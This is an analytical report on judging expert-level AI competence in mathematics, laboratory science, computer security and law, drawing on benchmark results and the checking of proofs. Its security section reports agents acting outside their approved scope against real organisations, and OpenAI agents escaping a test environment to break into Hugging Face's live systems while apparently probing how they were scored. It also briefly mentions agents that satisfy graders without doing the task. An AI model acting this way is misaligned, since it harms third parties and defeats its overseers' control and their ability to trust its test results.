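The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is about $10,000 per solved problem in the official run and $44,000 across all attempts, though the second figure includes the cost of solving some problems several times.

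GPT-6 Astra's 3% score is an average across problems, not its chance of solving each one. It solved Problems 74 and 126 on all ten attempts and failed on all 172 attempts at 56 others. If each of those 172 attempts had the same chance of success, that chance would very probably be below 2%. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the average combines a few problems that the model can solve dependably with many that it can't solve at all.

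A professional mathematician given three days for each problem would almost certainly solve none, so 3% is not a poor result. Nobody has tested mathematicians under the same conditions, but specialists had worked on most of these problems for decades, and most mathematicians are not expected to solve even one. The results are therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can add something new to mathematics, but poor evidence of how it compares with a professional on ordinary work.

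Requiring proofs in Lean may also have lowered the score. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model could find a correct argument for an Erdős problem and reach its spending limit while formalising it.

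Adamczewski and Bloom record that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, which were produced by an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that those without one could contain errors. The 3% figure was therefore soon out of date, though the release does not show how often the newer model succeeds.

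### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI had used the same unreleased model for its best-known result in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made a question about these equations one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a three-dimensional fluid that can't be compressed and starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up.

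OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of who did what:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
2. They gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others that it breaks down.
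3. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

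On this account, people chose the problem, shifted effort to whatever looked most promising and had the groups share ideas, while the agents did the mathematics. Ten thousand agents working for the full 88 hours would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. OpenAI researchers estimated that the effort cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. The result shows what such a system can achieve at that scale, but not what a university department could expect from it.

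The origin of some of the ideas is also disputed. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released their own AI-assisted results on the Euler equations. They had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before the pair released it. It initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

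Of the two Euler results, only Buckmaster and Alpöge's involves an outside force, which makes simple copying unlikely. But the dispute weakens the common argument that a model cannot have seen an unpublished solution. Researchers now type their unpublished ideas into AI tools, and outsiders can't check what happens to them.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A small program called the kernel checks this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The reader of a checked proof doesn't have to trust the AI system that produced it or the company that sells the system.

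However, a block of Lean code is not enough by itself to establish a theorem, because its author could redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or declare the conclusion as an axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore gives basic guidelines, one of which is that the proof must use only Lean's standard axioms.

The most thorough check so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Prime numbers thin out irregularly as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any point. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count strays from this estimate as little as possible. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, in the form of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four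 grounds:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and obtained the same proof file.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

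People had to judge whether the statement was the right one, and they always will have to, because a program can't determine what a mathematician had in mind. The rest is mechanical, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat it.

A check of this kind verifies the theorem but not the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without noting the change, and its Lean proof passed even though the original argument was wrong.

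Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For one estimate, the paper requires four more derivatives of a function than the result has (a derivative is a rate of change, and requiring more of them means requiring a smoother function). The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five more, because it uses a different infinite series. Another estimate differs in its form and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

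Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about methods that must work for every possible text. A mathematician or an AI system can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version line by line, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

OpenAI has announced more results since then. On 26 October it released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. Experts have only begun to work out what these mean. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematicians' sense. That is half of another Millennium problem. By late November, the checks on the results related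 to these prize problems had reached the following stages:

| Result | Who announced it | Machine check | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean accepts the proof | Clay institute calls the problem "apparently" settled but is still reviewing it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI, 26 October | Lean version of about 1 million lines | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean version matches the problem |
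| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude, 20 November | Several independent checkers accept it | Experts vetted the statement, but nobody has read the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | Incomplete, because a data file is missing | No report of an outside check |

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of values for the field, holds that proofs provide understanding as well as certainty. For most of the field's history the two came together, because checking a proof meant following it. Now a proof can be checked without being fully understood. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five physicists who vetted OpenAI's Yang–Mills result "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released.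 Alpöge wrote that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

This limits what a proof can teach other mathematicians, but they can still use the result. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a valid proof of it establishes them all, even if nobody can explain why the proof works. So the proof meets the requirements for participation, because it passes a check that the field accepts and its conclusion is immediately useful. It counts as a joint effort, however. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps.

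### Choosing problems worth solving

In every well-known AI success so far, people had chosen the problem. Erdős, who was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, posed or popularised the 68 conjectures, and OpenAI set its agents to work on a list that the Clay institute had drawn up 26 years earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the crucial intermediate statements in his work much harder than proving them.

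People had often chosen the approach too. Buckmaster and Alpöge used one that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem, for which no such groundwork exists, is still far off.

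If Witten is right, AI systems have so far been strongest at carrying out research programmes that people designed but lacked the time or patience to finish. This is valuable expert work, which many research mathematicians do for most of their careers. The evidence that AI systems can start such a programme is weaker. OpenAI encouraged its agents to try a variety of approaches to Navier–Stokes, so the agents may well have chosen some of those approaches themselves.

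Cheap AI labour could make the choice of problem less important. A mathematician who can work on only three problems in a decade has to pick carefully, whereas a company with 10,000 agents can try every problem on a list. But somebody still has to write the list, because a system that generates its own questions can produce any number of true but pointless theorems, and checking their proofs doesn't show which ones are important. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the organisation relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank the significance of the problems in another of its benchmarks.

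Judging a result also requires knowing what is already known. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had only searched the literature. SiliconANGLE adds that none of the ten new results OpenAI announced in August 2026 had been peer reviewed, although all had Lean certificates.

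In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, but only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures are rough, because some authors may not mention AI they used and others may give it too much credit. They suggest that using AI for some help has become common in mathematics much faster than using it for substantial parts of the research.

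In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, a task that left more to the agents' own judgement. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the results resemble METR's finding that agents designed no evaluation its staff considered useful.

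FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from a group at Berkeley, instead tests whether agents can beat code that researchers have already published. The same agent can look much more capable on a test like this, because a program can measure whether each new version comes closer to beating the published code. The agent can therefore try many variants and keep the best. In open-ended research, it has no score to show that an experiment doesn't answer the question or that a result is too weak to support the conclusion. If it doesn't notice such problems itself, it may use its whole budget on competent engineering for a bad study. Beating published code is a real contribution when people need faster or better code, but it doesn't test the judgement that the authors found lacking when they rejected the agents' work.

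### Doing laboratory work

The natural sciences have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A hypothesis about an enzyme or a drug has to be tested in experiments, which take weeks or years and can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. AI systems can propose ideas much faster than laboratories can test them.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have received an important part of the discovery from the group. Both accounts can be true, since a model can help with a discovery that others had largely made. A dated record of what the group told Claude, and of what Claude had produced before that, would show how much Claude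 added. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, anyone checking a claim of discovery by AI now has to examine what users told the system as well as what had been published.

Robin, a system of agents, produced an earlier and clearer example of a successful hypothesis. FutureHouse, the non-profit research organisation that audited Humanity's Last Exam, described the system in 2025. Robin proposed that ripasudil, a drug already used for another eye disease, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments and Robin analysed the data. The drug made retinal cells in the laboratory better at clearing debris, as Robin had predicted. This is the kind of useful result a competent biologist might publish. It does not show that the drug helps patients, and many drugs that work in cells fail in people.

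People did the bench work in both cases, and a model's advice doesn't necessarily make someone good at it. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, those who could use AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete a series of biology tasks than those who had only the internet. Models by then already matched or beat specialists on written science questions, but a novice still has to know which question to ask, notice when something has gone wrong and have hands steady enough to fix it. Much of this is the tacit knowledge that Collins describes.

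The trial tested novices using an AI assistant, not an AI system working alone, and today's models may give better help than those in the trial. It is therefore weak evidence about what current systems could do with a robotic laboratory or a trained technician. It does show that a high score on questions about laboratory work can't replace a test of the work itself.

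## Have AI systems reached expert level in computer security?

Computer security has unusually clear checks, because a researcher can often prove that a program has a flaw by using it to do something the program should prevent. *CyberGym*, a benchmark built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects, relies on this. The AI agent gets a description of a flaw and the project's code, and has to write a test that reproduces the flaw, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

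Besides helping with training, such checks let an agent discard its own bad guesses. But they favour finding flaws over the rest of a security professional's work. A large company has far more known flaws than it can fix this week, for example, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. A flaw can be real and still harmless. The faulty code may never run in the way the company has set up the program, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out. (Irregular is a company that tests the security skills of AI models.)

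Defence is harder to measure than attack because a successful defence has the same visible result as no attack. It also requires much more reliability. Suppose a network has 100 weak points and the defender has an independent 99% chance of closing each one. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and an attacker may need only one. An agent that can attack networks successfully could therefore still be far too unreliable to defend them.

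Professional testers also have to stay within the systems that the client has allowed them to attack. A test that checks only whether an exploit worked doesn't show whether the tester did this, because exploits work just as well on unauthorized systems.

Security researchers make similar complaints about their field's tests. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) object in *CyberGym-E2E* that existing tests don't cover the full cycle from discovering a flaw to repairing it. *From Controlled to the Wild* argues that tests with a fixed goal leave out the open-ended exploration and strategic decisions required in penetration testing, where a client pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

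### A time horizon for attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, keeps a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. Like METR, it uses the results to estimate an 80% time horizon, here measured in the working time of security experts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

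In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9 times a year. Leaving out any one model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. A horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 that doubled every 4.7 months would reach 12 hours, the length of the suite's longest task, in late 2027. But six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 was solving five of them on every attempt. AISI says it can't yet tell whether this is a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

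Like METR's suite, AISI's no longer has long enough tasks to answer that question. AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do. The times for the longest tasks are also rough, because AISI has few human times for the six longest. It timed experts on just over a third of the suite and otherwise relies on experts' estimates.

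### Attacks on simulated networks

Solving separate tasks doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack, in which every step depends on earlier ones. AISI tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site. AISI published the results for Zero Energy, its hardest range, on 1 December.

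| Range | Model | Complete runs | Reported by AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None | April 2026 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
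| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The improvement from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would be split between them at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. The first version got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

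Even failed runs completed many of the steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in its first test, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and results were still improving at that limit.

These two ranges had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would have to gain first. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Epoch AI reports a different objection from sceptics in a review of the evidence on Mythos. GPT-5.5 does about as well on many security tests, they point out, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is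 a reasonable point about danger, but it doesn't show that the model lacks skill, because danger also depends on who has access to a model and what safeguards it has.

### A range with no planted route

Zero Energy addresses some of the objections to the older ranges. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and its designers tried to make it secure rather than planting a way in for the model to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The work took five months. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

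This result is much more consistent than Mythos Preview's. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove perfect reliability, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would do that about one time in twenty. But even 78% is a high success rate against a network with no known way in. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

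However, a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore weak evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protective features, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

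Automatic protection software was running on the network's computers, but no security team was watching. Irregular's tests suggest that a team might have made a difference. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 100% of separate vulnerability research tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 100% of network attack tasks, up from 94%. Its evasion score was 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If evasion here means avoiding detection, as it normally does in security, a range without defenders does not test the skill in which the newer model had hardly improved.

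Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that it isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, because many of these networks are less secure than the simulated one. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that better tools or human guidance could improve the results, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

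For a direct comparison with people, the best evidence is a year older and comes from a real network.

### Ten professionals and a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had people and AI agents look for security flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team recruited ten security professionals, paid each of them $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. The university's IT staff helped check the findings and fixed the flaws. The researchers also built ARTEMIS, a harness in which a supervising model assigns work to several agents at once and another component checks their reports before submission. They ran it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models from several companies, and counted only the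 first ten hours of each run.

| Rank out of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 | 13 | 13 (100%) | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
| 3 | Person 2 | 8 | 8 (100%) | 90.0 |
| 4 | Person 4 | 13 | 13 (100%) | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 19.4 |

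The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to discover and exploit. ARTEMIS's rank depends only a little on this scoring. It would still have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings.

The formula doesn't penalize false alarms, though, and people made far fewer of them. About two of the ten professionals' 71 findings were false, or roughly 3%, compared with 18% and 45% for the two versions of ARTEMIS. If the formula had deducted five points for each false alarm, as many as it awarded for a high-severity flaw, the better version would have dropped from second place to fourth. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in to a system when the system had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that anyone looking at the screen would notice.

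ARTEMIS was poor at using graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that could only be reached through one. Eight of the ten people found that flaw. But ARTEMIS exploited an old server that none of the people did, because they gave up when their browsers would not open its page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it had the technical skill but did not always look in the right places.

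The study also shows that a benchmark can be a poor predictor of real-world results. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the simpler harness CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 came seventh in ARTEMIS and last in CyAgent. Claude Code and another agent refused to take part because of their safety restrictions, not a lack of ability.

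The study's cost comparison is too favorable to the AI systems. It gives $18 an hour for ARTEMIS and $60 for a professional, but the $18 version placed seventh. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, and neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched every run and could stop it.

Ten people are too few to represent the profession, and the conditions differed from ordinary work. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, which gives a person time to learn how a network is set up. The IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Still, the participants were qualified, the network was real and the university had reason to care about the findings. In 2025 an AI system could therefore match good professionals at finding flaws within ten hours, if someone was willing to sort out its false alarms. The models of late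 2026 are much stronger.

### Real products as targets

A live network changes from week to week, so nobody can repeat the Stanford test exactly with a new model. Irregular designed FrontierCyber to keep real targets and still allow fair comparisons. It gives an agent a real phone, database or other current product with its usual defences. The agent starts from a fixed position and has a goal, such as reading a protected file. Nobody has planted a flaw, and the agent gets no hint about where to look. It proves success by returning a hidden value that it could obtain only by reaching the goal.

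Because nobody knows the solution to a challenge in advance, nobody knows how hard it is or whether it can be solved. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand and revises the estimate after seeing how the models did. It also gives credit for partial progress. For instance, the testers install an app with a unique name on a phone where the agent may use only the browser. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably obtained information that the browser should not have revealed, which counts as progress even if the agent never reaches the goal.

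A failure on FrontierCyber is hard to interpret, because the target may have had no flaw that anyone could find. The results also go out of date as companies fix their products and flaws become public, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. The first runs found previously unknown flaws in several products, and Irregular was reporting them to the manufacturers. Its introduction to the benchmark gives no scores. Irregular says in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic use its tests, so it has a commercial interest in the tests' reputation.

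Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI nevertheless rates the model at its Critical level for security. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". AISI also uses the word for Zero Energy, and the same model solved that every time, so a claim that a model can attack hardened systems means little without a list of the defences that were running.

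Scores can also be much lower on fresh targets. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public test. OpenAI reportedly got 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memory may explain some of the gap, but the recent flaws are probably harder as well. If they were no harder than the old ones, the formula for contamination given earlier would imply that the model had solved the entire original test from memory.

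### Flaws that maintainers have to deal with

The strongest evidence of expertise comes from software that millions of people use, because many skilled people have already searched it for flaws. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, and a security researcher who found a fraction of that number would count as an expert on that basis alone. The new flaws it found in the Linux kernel are slightly weaker evidence because, although a working exploit shows that a flaw is real, the count comes from OpenAI rather than the kernel's maintainers.

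Counts of confirmed flaws leave out the time spent checking false or trivial reports. Suppose it takes a maintainer an hour to check a report. If the share of reports that are real matches the professionals' in the Stanford study, finding ten real flaws takes about 10 hours of checking. At the share for ARTEMIS with GPT-5, it takes 18 hours. If only one report in twenty is real, it takes 200 hours, and a volunteer project may be better off ignoring the reports.

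The share of valid reports depends on the people using the model as well as on the model. When Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, praised AI analysis, he meant analysis by skilled users. Skilled users test findings and discard duplicates before contacting a maintainer, while an unskilled user can forward the same model's output unchecked. Stenberg's praise is therefore evidence that AI can make an expert more productive, but much weaker evidence that it can work without one.

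Although GPT-6 Cyber found many flaws, it missed about six in ten of those in web applications. That hardly matters to an attacker, but a company deciding whether its website is safe to launch needs a tester that misses very little, and would be unwise to rely on a clean report from the model.

### Skill without regard for scope

Security professionals have to stay within the approved scope even when no filter stops them. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Cyber found about one violation of the approved scope in 1,400. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times in July 2026, with several models, open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, or about one in twelve, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The two rates don't contradict each other, because they come from different models under different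 conditions.

In the best-known case, also from July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped from their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion involved new flaws that the AI had found on its own, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A successful attack on a company's live systems is better evidence of technical skill than any score on a simulated network. But a human tester who attacked a company without its consent would probably be fired and might be prosecuted.

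## How should professional competence be judged?

Professions have to judge whether people can do the work and whether they should be allowed to do it alone. A company might fire a security tester for breaking into the wrong network, even if it has no complaint about the tester's skill. Medical schools have been unusually explicit about this, because trainees eventually treat patients without a supervisor in the room. But the schools developed their methods for people, and some of the assumptions behind those methods fail for machines.

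### From knowing to doing

*The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990) arranges the ways of assessing doctors in a pyramid with four levels. From bottom to top, the levels cover whether a doctor *knows* the facts, *knows how* to apply them, *shows how* in a test, and *does* the work. *Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) separates the top level from the others because that level concerns normal practice, not an artificial test.

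| Level | A typical test for a doctor | Comparable evidence about AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Factual exam | GPQA |
| Knows how | Written patient cases | Set problems, as in FrontierMath |
| Shows how | Consultation with an actor who plays the patient | Coding benchmarks and cyber ranges |
| Does | Observation at work | Code that maintainers merged, flaws that Mozilla fixed |

A doctor who treats patients well almost certainly has the knowledge at the base of Miller's pyramid, but having that knowledge is much weaker evidence that a doctor treats patients well. Assessors therefore need a different method for each level. *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) recounts Miller's view that no single method could capture medical practice.

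Even at one level, a few cases are not enough. In a review of decades of research, van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), in *The assessment of professional competence*, report that a candidate's performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on another, even within the same specialty. If scores on any two cases have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of an average over *n* cases is

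*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As an illustration, if scores on different cases correlate at *r* = 0.1, ten cases give a reliability of only 0.53, and it takes 36 to reach 0.8. Van der Vleuten and colleagues say that even a barely reliable score takes at least three to four hours of testing. If AI agents' performance is as uneven across tasks as medical students' is across cases, a ten-task benchmark like Real-SWE provides little evidence about which of two similar agents is better.

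The review also bears on whether to use scripts or human reviewers as graders. Medical schools introduced standardised exams with checklists because they distrusted examiners' personal impressions. The checklists turned out to be no more reliable than impressions, as long as enough examiners saw enough cases, and overall ratings better distinguished levels of expertise. When van der Vleuten and colleagues introduced such an exam at their own school, students immediately began memorising the checklists. The same problem arises when AI agents satisfy a grader without doing the task.

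### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and computing, and the legal technology company Casetext had run the test and called the result "a watershed moment", according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). American states use the exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, above the usual pass mark of 270.

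Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no official source for the percentile, because the organisation that writes the exam does not publish any. The figure matches a chart for an exam held in Illinois in February. Most people who sit the bar in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would rank in other groups:

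| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. By Martínez's estimate, 62% of first-time candidates score below 298 and 31% score below the pass mark. Among those who pass, the share below 298 is (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its results agree with this calculation. The estimates assume scores follow a bell curve, and the researchers behind the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But the choice of comparison group clearly matters,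 and a claim about lawyers should use people who passed.

GPT-4's bar exam score is better supported for multiple choice than for writing. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got 75.6% of the answers right, against 75.7% in the original study. However, the prompt made a large difference. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9%, which would put it at the 48th percentile of those who passed. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%, which would put it at the 82nd. In the original study, lawyers on the research team graded the written part. They did not report using the official scoring guidelines or having any training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew which answers came from GPT-4.

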